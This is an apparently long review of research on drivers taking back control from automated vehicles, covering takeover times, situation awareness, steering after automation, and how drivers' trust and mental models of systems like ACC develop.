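Most of these experiments involved emergencies, but many takeovers will be routine, such as at a planned highway exit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without time pressure. Its 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the simulated car issued a takeover request. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the experiment's speed of 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels about 800 meters in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer than those who were monitoring, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed earlier experiments. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues,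 2018) reports that the median takeover without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than in those experiments, depending on what the driver had been doing.

These people did not necessarily need the 25 seconds they took. When there is no hurry, drivers check the mirrors and adjust how they are sitting before they take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so, a distinction they borrow from Heikki Summala, who reviewed research on braking in manual driving. An experiment without time pressure also measures what drivers choose to do with the time, so an emergency experiment comes closer to measuring ability. This could be one reason the team found no consistent effect of age, even though simple reactions slow as people get older.

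Confusing relaxed takeover times with emergency ones can lead to bad designs. Engineers who treat relaxed times as the minimum that drivers need will conclude that emergency takeovers are hopeless. If they instead apply a seven-second budget from emergency experiments to every highway exit, drivers will feel rushed, and Eriksson warned that they may then swerve or brake harshly for no good reason.

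The effect of extra time also levels off. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that Liang and colleagues list, drivers given 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. In another, by Huang and Pitts, increasing the time available from four seconds to seven made almost no difference (1.75 against 1.79 seconds).

### How the decision to act builds up

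Choice may be only part of the explanation, because a distant hazard is also harder to recognize. Evidence-accumulation models offer a possible mechanism, in which the driver in effect keeps a running tally of signs that they need to act. The tally rises quickly when the hazard is obvious and slowly when it isn't, with random ups and downs. The driver starts to move when the tally reaches a threshold.

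Suppose the threshold is 10 points and the tally usually rises by 5 points a second, so the driver decides after 2 seconds. If it rises half as fast, the decision takes 4 seconds, 2 seconds longer. If it rises one and a half times as fast, the decision takes 1.3 seconds, only 0.7 seconds shorter. Equal variation in the rate in either direction therefore produces a few very slow responses but no correspondingly fast ones. Takeover times in experiments are skewed in the same way.

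In models of braking, the evidence is often how fast the image of the obstacle grows in the driver's eye. For a car at constant speed, the image of a stationary obstacle seven seconds away grows only about half as fast as that of one five seconds away. This would make drivers with a longer time budget respond more slowly even if they were trying equally hard. Drivers with time to spare can also set a higher threshold, waiting until they are surer before they respond, which is closer to what Summala meant by motivation. We can't determine from average takeover times how much each effect contributes.

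*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues. They concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, and that evidence accumulation is the most promising way to model both. But most researchers still report only averages.

### Why the average is a poor design target

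Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Let the median be 3 seconds and the spread of the logarithms, sigma, be 0.5. These numbers are only an illustration, but the shape is realistic. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median, and in this example it is 13% higher. One driver in twenty takes longer than

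3 s × e^(1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 6.8 s

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 92 meters in 3 seconds and 208 meters in 6.8 seconds. Drivers take an average of 3.4 seconds to start steering or braking, so a car that allowed only that long would give about 40% of them too little time. Even with ten seconds, about one driver in 125 would not have started.

Two groups can also have the same mean even if their slowest drivers take very different times. If sigma were 0.7 and the mean still 3.4 seconds, one driver in twenty would take longer than 8.4 seconds instead of 6.8. In practice, the mean is some guide to the slowest times, because experiments with longer average times also had more variation. But Zhang's team warn that crashes may come from extreme cases that their data can't capture, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

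In a review of 100 articles, first published in 2025, Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. Researchers recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. In the ten studies they could use to calculate this buffer, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets left an average of 6 seconds beyond that.

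The 6-second figure partly reflects which time budgets the researchers chose to test, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of how long drivers need. Eight of the ten recommendations were for the longest budget the researchers had tested, or longer. Longer warnings are also harder to provide, since a ten-second warning at 110 km/h requires detecting the problem about 300 meters ahead. Drivers may also dismiss a request as a false alarm if it comes long before there is anything to see. Liang's team therefore expects takeovers to improve as the budget grows and then get somewhat worse, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet quantified.

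### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

Researchers judge the quality of a takeover mainly by how close the car came to a collision and how roughly the driver handled it. In the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, the most common measures were how much the car wandered within its lane (19 papers) and the minimum time to collision (17), while only seven papers counted collisions.

Gold and colleagues measured roughness by combining braking and sideways acceleration:

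combined acceleration = √(braking² + sideways²)

A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 5 m/s². The higher this number, the closer the tires are to losing their grip. With five seconds available, drivers coming out of automation reached an average peak of 6.8 m/s², compared with 2.9 for those who had been driving manually. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Drivers with less time also made fewer mirror and shoulder checks, and three of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. The researchers concluded that people with less time respond faster but worse. But the difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment clearly shows that coming out of automation increased peak acceleration, but not that having two seconds less did.

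No single measure is enough to judge how well a driver takes back control. A driver who brakes as hard as possible may keep a long minimum time to collision with the obstacle ahead but give the car behind almost no chance to stop.

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) timed the whole maneuver in a simulator. They had 38 people take over for either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed car in the left lane. Before the takeover request, participants had no secondary task, had a conversation or did an auditory memory task. They took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed car, and the secondary tasks made no significant difference to either time.

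These times run from the driver's first input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. They are not takeover times, because they leave out the period before the first input, when a distracted driver would be slow to respond. The two hazards also called for different maneuvers, which could explain much of the difference in times between them. It is still plausible that conversation and the memory task had no effect, because Zhang and colleagues found that tasks slowed drivers when they occupied the eyes or hands, but found no clear effect from listening or mental effort alone. Oddly, participants rated takeovers with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task, so the task may not have required as much mental effort as the researchers intended.

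### Drivers who get no request

The main objection to applying these results to partial automation is that Level 2 drivers often get no takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* notes that drivers begin many Level 2 takeovers themselves, so there is no request from which to measure response time. The study instead measures the time from the driver's first action to the moment the automation switches off.

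Leaving the takeover request out of a Level 3 experiment would not solve the problem. In experiments that compared takeovers with and without a request, drivers were 0.58 seconds slower without one. But across all the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, takeovers without a request were faster on average (2.40 seconds against 2.75), probably because most experiments without requests were at Level 2, where participants were already supposed to be watching the road.

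A driver who is watching the road may do better than any of these numbers by seeing roadworks ahead and taking over before the automation has difficulty. Most experiments don't allow this. Kuehn and colleagues told even the participants who supervised the automation to wait for the request, and 90% of them had their hands on the wheel within about 2.5 seconds of it.

In a silent failure, no sound prompts the driver to take over. A driver who is looking elsewhere, or who sees the hazard but expects the car to handle it, may hit the obstacle before taking over, and would then be missing from the average takeover time. Experiments on silent failures therefore have to count how many drivers respond in time, as well as measure how quickly they respond.

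## Experiments on regaining awareness and steady control

To regain full control, drivers have to know what is happening around the car and be able to steer it smoothly, and these abilities can return at different speeds. A driver who brakes two seconds after a takeover request may still not know what is in the next lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. According to *Getting the driver back into the loop*, earlier research suggests that drivers can steady the car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but that they make better decisions, such as whether to change lanes, when they have more time.

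### Looking up from a phone

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, understanding and projection. Suppose a driver in the middle lane looks up from a phone. At the first level, they see brake lights ahead and a motorcycle in the left mirror. At the second, they understand that the traffic ahead is stopping and the motorcycle is gaining on them. At the third, they foresee that the motorcycle will be alongside by the time they could change lanes, so they have to brake. A driver who has reached only the first level might see the motorcycle, assume there is room, and pull out in front of it.

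Researchers can test awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking drivers where the other cars were or what was about to happen. They can also leave the scene in view and time the answers. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* notes that such questions can be intrusive, which is one reason many researchers now record eye movements instead. Gaze is easy to measure continuously, but it is mostly evidence of perception, the first level of situation awareness. It can't show whether a driver who looked at a motorcycle realized how fast it was going.

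*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* collects several estimates of how long awareness takes to build. Lu and colleagues showed people videos of different lengths of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the layout of the traffic. People needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. Fisher and colleagues found that drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of hidden or developing hazards. In simulated scenarios, people took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over.

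Speeds probably take longer to judge than positions because a driver has to watch a car for a while to see whether it is getting closer. But the levels don't have to return in strict order. Anticipating a hazard is closer to Endsley's third level, yet Fisher's 8 seconds for it is near the bottom of Lu's range for the traffic layout. Drivers can probably recognize one developing hazard without knowing where every car is. Reproducing the whole layout is also harder than finding out whether one lane is free, so a driver probably needs less than 20 seconds for a single decision.

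### Where drivers look after a request

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, recorded drivers' gaze on public roads in Gothenburg. A person in the back seat drove the car with a second, hidden steering wheel and pedals, so that it seemed to the 30 participants, all Volvo employees, to drive itself. Participants did not have to supervise and could use their phones. After four to six minutes, a tone sounded, the instrument panel displayed a message that the automation was ending, and they had six seconds to switch the automation off.

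Participants looked at the road 41% of the time during automation, compared with 75% when driving by hand. One second after the request to take over, only 8% of their gaze was on the road, because many had looked down at the instrument panel. Their attention to the road returned to normal about 15 seconds after the request. By then they had been driving for some time, since they had only six seconds to take over and the average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' collection took 2.7 seconds. Participants showed no clear improvement over four takeovers in one session.

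The design of this car probably made the problem worse. A shrinking bar on the panel showed the time remaining, and drivers switched off the automation by holding two buttons while two more bars moved together on the same panel. A car that alerted drivers only by sound and let them switch off the automation by turning the wheel might have drawn their eyes down less.

In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) found that drivers' attention was similarly drawn away from the road in a Level 3 simulator, even though the 34 participants had no phone or other secondary task. A tablet displayed the system's messages and had a button for taking over. The share of time participants spent looking at the tablet was about nine times as large during takeovers as during manual driving. They also looked more at the central mirror and less through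 the windshield. Some of these glances were useful, since checking the mirror is part of a good takeover and the tablet explained what to do, but all of them took time away from watching the road. A Level 2 driver who was already watching the road has less to catch up on, although a dashboard message could distract them in the same way.

### Does awareness make takeovers better?

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested how well awareness predicts the quality of a takeover. In their Level 3 simulator, 57 people drove on a motorway with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometer. They also did a memory task with three versions, all of which involved watching a blue box change position. In the hardest version, they pressed a button whenever the box returned to where it had been two steps earlier. Each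 person had one takeover in each of the nine combinations of traffic and task, with seven seconds to avoid a crash ahead.

The researchers used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure drivers' awareness and their spare capacity, which is a driver's ability to handle the takeover minus the demands of the takeover. They then tested whether adding either measure improved predictions based on driver characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. Adding awareness reduced the typical error by 9 to 10% when predicting how soon drivers looked at the road and pressed the button for manual control. Awareness did not significantly improve predictions of how sharply they steered, accelerated or braked, but spare capacity reduced those errors by 10 to 14%. Drivers with less spare capacity made more abrupt movements. Neither measure helped to predict the minimum time to collision.

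This suggests an alert driver can respond quickly and still handle the car roughly if the situation is too much for them. But drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover, and someone who has just swerved may well decide they weren't very capable. The awareness measures are also weak. They included how often drivers looked at the road, which is bound to be related to how soon they looked at it, and nobody tested what drivers knew about the traffic. The experiment therefore can't rule out that better awareness leads to smoother takeovers.

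### How looking guides steering

On a bend, drivers look at the stretch of road they are about to reach and steer toward it. As the car turns, the view changes and they adjust their gaze and steering again. They also use the road just in front of the car to stay in the lane. Researchers call this continuous link between seeing and steering perceptual-motor coupling. As Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automatic steering breaks this link because the driver's gaze no longer guides their hands. The driver's movements also no longer change the view, so the driver gets no practice in how the car responds.

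Navarro and colleagues compared drivers who avoided an obstacle after automatic steering with drivers who had been steering all along. According to Lee and colleagues, automatic steering led drivers to look further ahead more often. After taking over, these drivers veered further to the side and had a shorter time to collision.

Looking further ahead is not necessarily bad, and some normal habits persist under automation. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that drivers track points on the road ahead much the same way whether or not they are steering. The experiment did not test how well gaze and steering worked together, and its gentle road would have made this hard to see. Drivers' eyes could therefore behave normally while the link between gaze and steering is not in use. We can't be sure that losing this link caused the poor steering in Navarro's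 experiment, because surprise or a late decision could also make a driver swerve.

### How long steering stays unsettled

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, used the University of Leeds simulator to follow drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They reported on 37 people, who traveled on a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. The automation came back on after about a minute of manual driving.

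In both drives, people took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the automation had switched off on schedule, and their gaze was also steadier. They looked at the center of the road for about the same share of the minute in both drives (73% and 72%), but after an unscheduled switch-off this share jumped at 15 to 20 seconds and then fell until about 40 to 45 seconds.

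Predictability may not explain this difference, because drivers had always been looking away just before an unscheduled switch-off. None of the drives was manual throughout, so we don't know how steadily the same people would have steered without automation. After scheduled switch-offs, the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane was 27 centimeters, which leaves plenty of room on a motorway, so the 40-second figure doesn't mean that drivers are in danger for that long. The extra wandering would matter more on a narrow road or if the driver had to swerve. Louw and colleagues found that drivers who had to avoid something after automation reached higher sideways acceleration than manual drivers. Gold and colleagues found the same.

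### A test track with few aftereffects

An automation aftereffect is worse driving that persists once the automation is off. It can include late responses and harsh avoidance maneuvers, and in simulators it seems to get worse the longer the automation has been on. In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2022) tested whether this also happens in a real car. On a test track, drivers received a takeover request after a short or long period of automation and then came to a roadworks zone.

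The drivers all switched off the automation well before the roadworks, and none of them crashed. They started to steer around the zone at about the same time as manual drivers, or earlier, regardless of how long the automation had been on. The only signs of an aftereffect were slightly higher speeds and accelerations. Pipkorn could not tell whether the aftereffect was so small because the track was more realistic than a simulator or because of the timing of the request and the appearance of the roadworks.

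If realism explains the difference, simulators may exaggerate aftereffects in general. If timing explains it, aftereffects may be real but brief. Drivers would then avoid them only when they have some time between taking over and meeting a hazard, and a silent failure doesn't give them that time.

### Drivers who see a hazard and wait

Lee's team studied what happens when nothing prompts the driver. In the Leeds simulator, 48 people each drove through a city at 30 mph (48 km/h) four times, for about nine minutes each time. They drove by hand and with hands-off Level 2 automation, once each by day and after dark. The automation kept the car in its lane and held its speed, but the researchers told participants that it could not detect or respond to hazards. Participants had to watch for hazards themselves and respond by steering, braking or pressing a button.

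Each drive had six events. A pedestrian walked toward the road from the left, another did so from the right, and an oncoming car signaled a turn across the participant's path. Each happened twice, once as a real hazard and once as a false alarm in which the pedestrian or car stopped and waited. The table shows when, on average, drivers first braked or steered, relative to the moment the hazard developed, such as when the pedestrian stepped into the road.

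| Hazard | Manual | Level 2 | Delay with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At this speed, a car travels about 13 meters in 0.97 seconds. Lee and colleagues conclude that most drivers acted before a hazard developed when driving manually and after it developed when using automation. This pattern is clear in the averages for the pedestrian from the left. For the oncoming car, drivers on average acted before the hazard developed in both modes, but about a second later with automation. Manual drivers were also more likely to respond to the pedestrians who eventually stopped at the roadside.

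Automation delayed drivers' responses but not their first look at the hazards. In five of the six events, they first looked at about the same time with and without automation. In the sixth, they looked about half a second earlier with automation, but the researchers suspect this was chance. At night, drivers spotted pedestrians from the left about half a second later, although for the one who crossed, the difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Yet drivers were no slower at night to brake or steer for any of the real hazards, and darkness did not change the effect of automation. How soon drivers notice a hazard therefore does not always predict how soon they respond, and a study that recorded only gaze would have missed the main effect of automation.

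Drivers may have waited because they expected the car to respond, despite what they had been told. This would fit *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, in which drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. They also had to move their hands back to the wheel, and Hussain and colleagues found that drivers respond faster to silent failures if their hands are already on it.

The instructions may also have contributed, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason not to brake for a pedestrian who might stop. The researchers also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a response. This could favor manual driving, since a manual driver may sometimes steer that much just to stay in the lane. These problems might account for some of the difference, but a driver who waits to see what a pedestrian does still has less room to stop.

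### Warnings that tell drivers where to go

A warning can give drivers some of the information they haven't had time to gather. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025) tested spoken warnings on 48 drivers who had their hands on the wheel of a simulated Level 2 car. The screens went blank for at least four seconds. When the picture returned, the automation was off, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead and a truck blocked one of the lanes beside it. Just before or as the picture returned, drivers heard "left" or "right" in the matching ear, or "look" in both. The directional warnings indicated the side with the free lane in one drive and the side with the truck in the other.

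| Warning | First steering | First steered the right way | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the free lane | 0.51 s | 94% | 3.6 m/s² |
| Toward the truck | 0.55 s | 95% | 3.7 m/s² |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% | 4.3 m/s² |

This is a large benefit, but Zhang and colleagues found that alerts pointing toward the hazard did not make drivers faster. The blank screens may explain the difference. Drivers heard the word up to 0.6 seconds before the picture returned, and the researchers started timing only when it returned, so those who heard a direction could start preparing before timing began. Each driver also faced 48 of these emergencies, all of which they could resolve by steering left or right.

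On a real road, the car would have to detect the hazard and know which lane was free, so this kind of warning can't help in a silent failure. It could also be dangerous if the car were wrong, because a driver who hears "left" and steers left in half a second has probably not had time to check whether the lane is empty.

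## Experiments on learning what the system cannot do

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, some drivers responded late to hazards despite clear instructions. They may have given more weight to what they kept seeing the car do than to what a researcher had told them beforehand.

A driver's mental model starts to form before the first drive. The owner's manual should be its main source, but nobody knows how often people read it, according to *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021). People also pick up ideas from articles that call Tesla's Autopilot "self-driving" and from online videos, including one of a driver playing cards with the system on. Wrong ideas can affect how people use the car. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites a survey in which drivers who didn't know the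 limits of ACC were more willing to use it beyond them.

Experience then adds to drivers' mental model of the system, sometimes misleadingly. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Itoh in which some drivers expected ACC to slow down for a car that was already stationary. ACC could not do this, but the drivers had repeatedly watched it slow down behind cars that were braking to a stop, which looks much the same from the driver's seat.

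### Three descriptions of the same system

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology tested how much the first description drivers receive of ACC matters. According to Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, 51 people each read one of three descriptions. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks, with identical ACC.

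The groups' mental models gradually converged on the correct one, but their levels of trust did not converge. Trust rose steadily in the correctly informed group and also rose, from a lower starting point, among people who had read false warnings. It fell throughout among those who had read nothing about the problems. The correctly informed group met the same problems without losing trust, so the decline seems to have come from being surprised by them.

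Participants also did a visual task while driving. The researchers counted how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expect trouble will avoid such a task. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations that ACC might not handle. Drivers given the idealized description did less only after ACC had failed in a similar situation. Drivers given false warnings had become less cautious by the second drive.

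Forgetting a false warning does no harm, but a driver can't tell it from a true warning about a rare problem until that problem happens.

### Trust levels off before rare problems turn up

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues ran their study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, on real roads. Fifteen people who had never used ACC read about it in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement.

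Suppose a new driver takes 10 seconds to set the system on the first drive, and that this time falls by 20% with each doubling:

time on drive N ≈ 10 s × N^(−0.32)

The driver then needs 8 seconds on the second drive, 6.4 on the fourth and 5.1 on the eighth. The time falls by 2 seconds between the first and second drives, but by only 1.3 seconds between the fourth and eighth.

In the road study, all three measures leveled off after the fifth drive, which was 185 km or about three and a half hours of driving. *Trust in automated vehicles* reports that trust rose steeply after the first session and never fell substantially. With only 15 drivers, though, small changes later on would have been hard to detect.

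The effect of practice follows a power law, but drivers get no practice with a limit they never encounter. If a failure happens once every 1,000 km on average, about five drivers in six will not have experienced it after 185 km. The drivers in the road study had read about real limits in the manual, but the limits they didn't encounter tended to disappear from their mental models, as the false limits had in the simulator. Beggiato's thesis recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of these limits.

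In *Designer Driving*, Kazi and colleagues had 15 people spend ten days using a simulated adaptive cruise control (ACC) system that was 100%, 50% or 0% reliable. Trust rose among those with the reliable system, but there was evidence that people's trust did not match the reliability they had experienced.

One failure does not necessarily have a lasting effect, either. In *The more you know* (2019), Kraus and colleagues report that trust in a highly automated car fell after a takeover or a malfunction, then recovered as people kept using it. In their second experiment, trust did not fall after a malfunction among drivers with a more transparent system. Similarly, in Chemnitz, problems that drivers knew about in advance did not reduce their trust.

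### What training changes

Russell and colleagues tested training in a real car at Virginia Tech. They modified a 2015 Infiniti to have two versions of automatic steering. The better version kept the car in the center of its lane and followed most bends, while the worse one drifted from side to side and could not follow bends without help. Half of the 96 drivers learned in training that they might need to intervene "in rare circumstances," and the other half that they would probably have to. Half of each group drove with the version that matched their training, and the rest drove with the other.

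Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then made 12 runs on the Smart Road test track at 40 mph (64 km/h). Depending on the run, they texted, watched a video or had no secondary task. The seventh run included an emergency without any alert. For half the participants, a safety driver in the back seat secretly steered the car onto the right-hand lane marking. For the rest, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a car that had braked sharply to 20 mph.

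On public roads, drivers trained to expect more of the system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the steering they had. But neither the training nor the quality of the steering clearly affected how soon the emergency was over. In 13 cases, the driver did nothing for six seconds and an experimenter had to step in.

Another simulator experiment also suggests that reading about a system is poor preparation for an emergency. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes how 32 people responded when automatic emergency braking slowed the car for no reason. They could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 failed to. Sixteen had received the kind of information found in a car manual, so at least nine of those 16 must have failed.

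Hungund, Pai and Pradhan (2024), in *Does training improve users' mental models about adaptive cruise control?*, note that earlier studies suggest training improves drivers' mental models. It is less clear how long the improvement lasts. The Virginia Tech session took about four hours, so it can't show what drivers would remember a month later. The Chemnitz results suggest retention depends on what drivers encounter on the road. Drivers remembered problems that kept coming up, but their knowledge of the others began to fade within weeks.

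### When the steering stops and the speed control doesn't

Even a well-trained driver can be wrong about which functions are on. The time the driver has to notice the mistake depends on the road. Suppose faded lane markings put lane centering into standby at 108 km/h (30 meters per second) while ACC keeps running. An icon on the display changes from green to white, and the car has 80 centimeters between each side and the edge of the lane.

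On a straight road, very little happens at first. If the car points 0.1 degrees away from the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at about 5 centimeters per second and takes 15 seconds to reach the line. All this time, the driver may believe that the car is steering. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 meters, a car that goes straight on reaches the line much sooner:

t = √(2 × 1,000 m × 0.8 m) ÷ 30 m/s ≈ 1.3 s

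A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel it go slack, but a hands-free driver can rely only on the icon and the car's path. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* also tested a bend the system could not handle. Drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to start steering, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. All 32 moved into the oncoming lane. Some may have known the system was failing but reacted too slowly, so this doesn't show how many were confused about the mode.

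The controls can add to the confusion. In the Virginia Tech car, pressing the brake switched off both functions, but using the turn signal suspended only the steering. A driver who signals, decides against changing lanes and forgets about the signal could end up in the situation above even if the lane markings are fine.

Russell and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Banks and Stanton that looked at this kind of error more directly. Drivers relied on the display to work out whether they or the car were in control, but the display confused them. Almost a quarter failed to regain control after the system prompted them to. It is hard to tell how common such errors are on the road, because a driver who does nothing may think the car is steering, or may know that it isn't but not have noticed the bend. Researchers can ask drivers which functions they think are on, but the question leads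 them to check. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists mode confusion and wrong mental models as common issues with Level 2 systems.

### Drivers who saw the object and still hit it

A driver can also know which functions are on and still expect too much of them. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* gives this as the reason 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they were looking at. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the video of these 76 drivers to see what each did and when.

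The car, a Volvo XC90, followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a track near Gothenburg. It seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. Sixteen participants had read instructions and 60 had received classroom training. The researchers had told all of them to intervene whenever necessary, for example if there were objects in the lane.

The object, a garbage bag or an inflatable car, first became visible 11 seconds ahead, as the participant's car came over a crest. About three seconds later, the car in front hid it again, then swerved out of the lane, leaving the participant about three seconds to avoid the object. The participant's car did not brake or give a warning.

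| Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |
| Could take hands off | 12 of 46 |
| Met the inflatable car | 8 of 30 |
| Met the garbage bag | 13 of 46 |
| Reported high trust | 21 of 46 |
| Reported medium or low trust | 0 of 30 |

All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road for the final two seconds, so looking away at the last moment can't explain these crashes. Most also seem to have noticed the object early. Drivers with high and low trust first looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before they reached it. But the high-trust drivers typically steered only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act.

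Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues apply to driving in *Great expectations*. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to keep the error in its predictions small. Drivers who know they have to brake will do so once the obstacle's image grows more than they are comfortable with, but drivers who expect the car to brake will tolerate more growth because they think the braking is about to start. In a 2019 experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, drivers whose ACC failed without warning braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which doesn't slow down for the vehicle ahead.

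The evidence on trust is weakened by the fact that participants rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag has a good reason to say that they trusted the car to avoid it. Participants also rated their trust in the automation to handle that particular conflict, which is almost the same as saying what they had expected it to do. This may explain an apparent disagreement with *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), which found that drivers' mental models affected how they reacted to an ACC failure, but their trust in ACC did not.

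Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead in the half hour before the object appeared. A monitoring system could perhaps have identified many of these drivers in advance, even though their gaze looked normal at the end. The test track may also have encouraged people to wait, since there was no other traffic and they knew they were in an experiment.

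Drivers are sometimes right to wait for the car to act. Several of the Virginia Tech drivers did not brake for the slow car because they wanted to "see what the car would do," and the ACC slowed their cars in time. *Do you trust me?* reports that, after a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers let the car make its own evasive maneuver when a hazard suddenly appeared. Until the last second or two, drivers who are right to wait behave much like drivers who are about to crash.

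### Five drives home in Munich

Nkusi and colleagues studied how drivers change over repeated city trips, and whether encountering the system's limits during those trips helps them. The 45 participants had never used partial automation in a city. Each drove a 25-minute simulated commute five times, with one or two days between drives. The researchers asked them to imagine going home after a busy day, and provided a tablet with videos and a quiz. Before every drive, they also reminded participants that they had to monitor the car.

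The hands-free system could handle traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs. For 22 participants, it worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. On every drive, the other 23 encountered five situations it could not handle, such as certain left turns, a parked mail van or heavy rain, and got a four-second warning each time. Both groups had the same gaze monitoring.

About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, the system failed without alerting the driver. A construction barrier blocked the lane, and a sign 50 meters before it set a speed limit of 10 km/h. The car did not respond to either. A driver passing the sign at 30 km/h had a time to collision of 5.8 seconds and could have stopped by braking very gently, at about 0.7 m/s².

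| Response to the silent failure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Minimum TTC below 1.5 s, including collisions | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The near misses are more worrying than passing the sign before acting, which is not dangerous in itself. Drivers who had met the system's limits reacted sooner than those in the other group. A randomly chosen driver who had met limits would react faster than a randomly chosen driver from the other group about 67% of the time. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 84%, and there were too few collisions to compare the groups on that measure.

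Overall, participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this hardly changed over the five drives. In the group without limits, however, single glances away tended to get longer until the fourth drive. They got shorter on the fifth, perhaps because participants expected something to happen in the final session. The researchers did not test these changes statistically. The gaze monitoring may have kept the total time looking away down while still allowing longer glances.

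Trust before each drive rose over the sessions in both groups. Averaged over all five drives, it was 3.54 out of 5 in the group that met no system limits and 3.21 in the group that did. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that meeting limits restrains trust. The limits may have had some effect, but they can't account for the whole gap, because the second group already reported lower trust before its first drive. The data also show no clear difference in how trust developed in the two groups.

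### Vigilance, or waiting for the warning?

Before the second Munich study, Nkusi and colleagues thought announced limits could affect drivers in two ways. Drivers might learn that the system can't handle everything and watch more carefully, or they might learn that the car always warns them in time and stop watching, which would make a failure without warning more dangerous.

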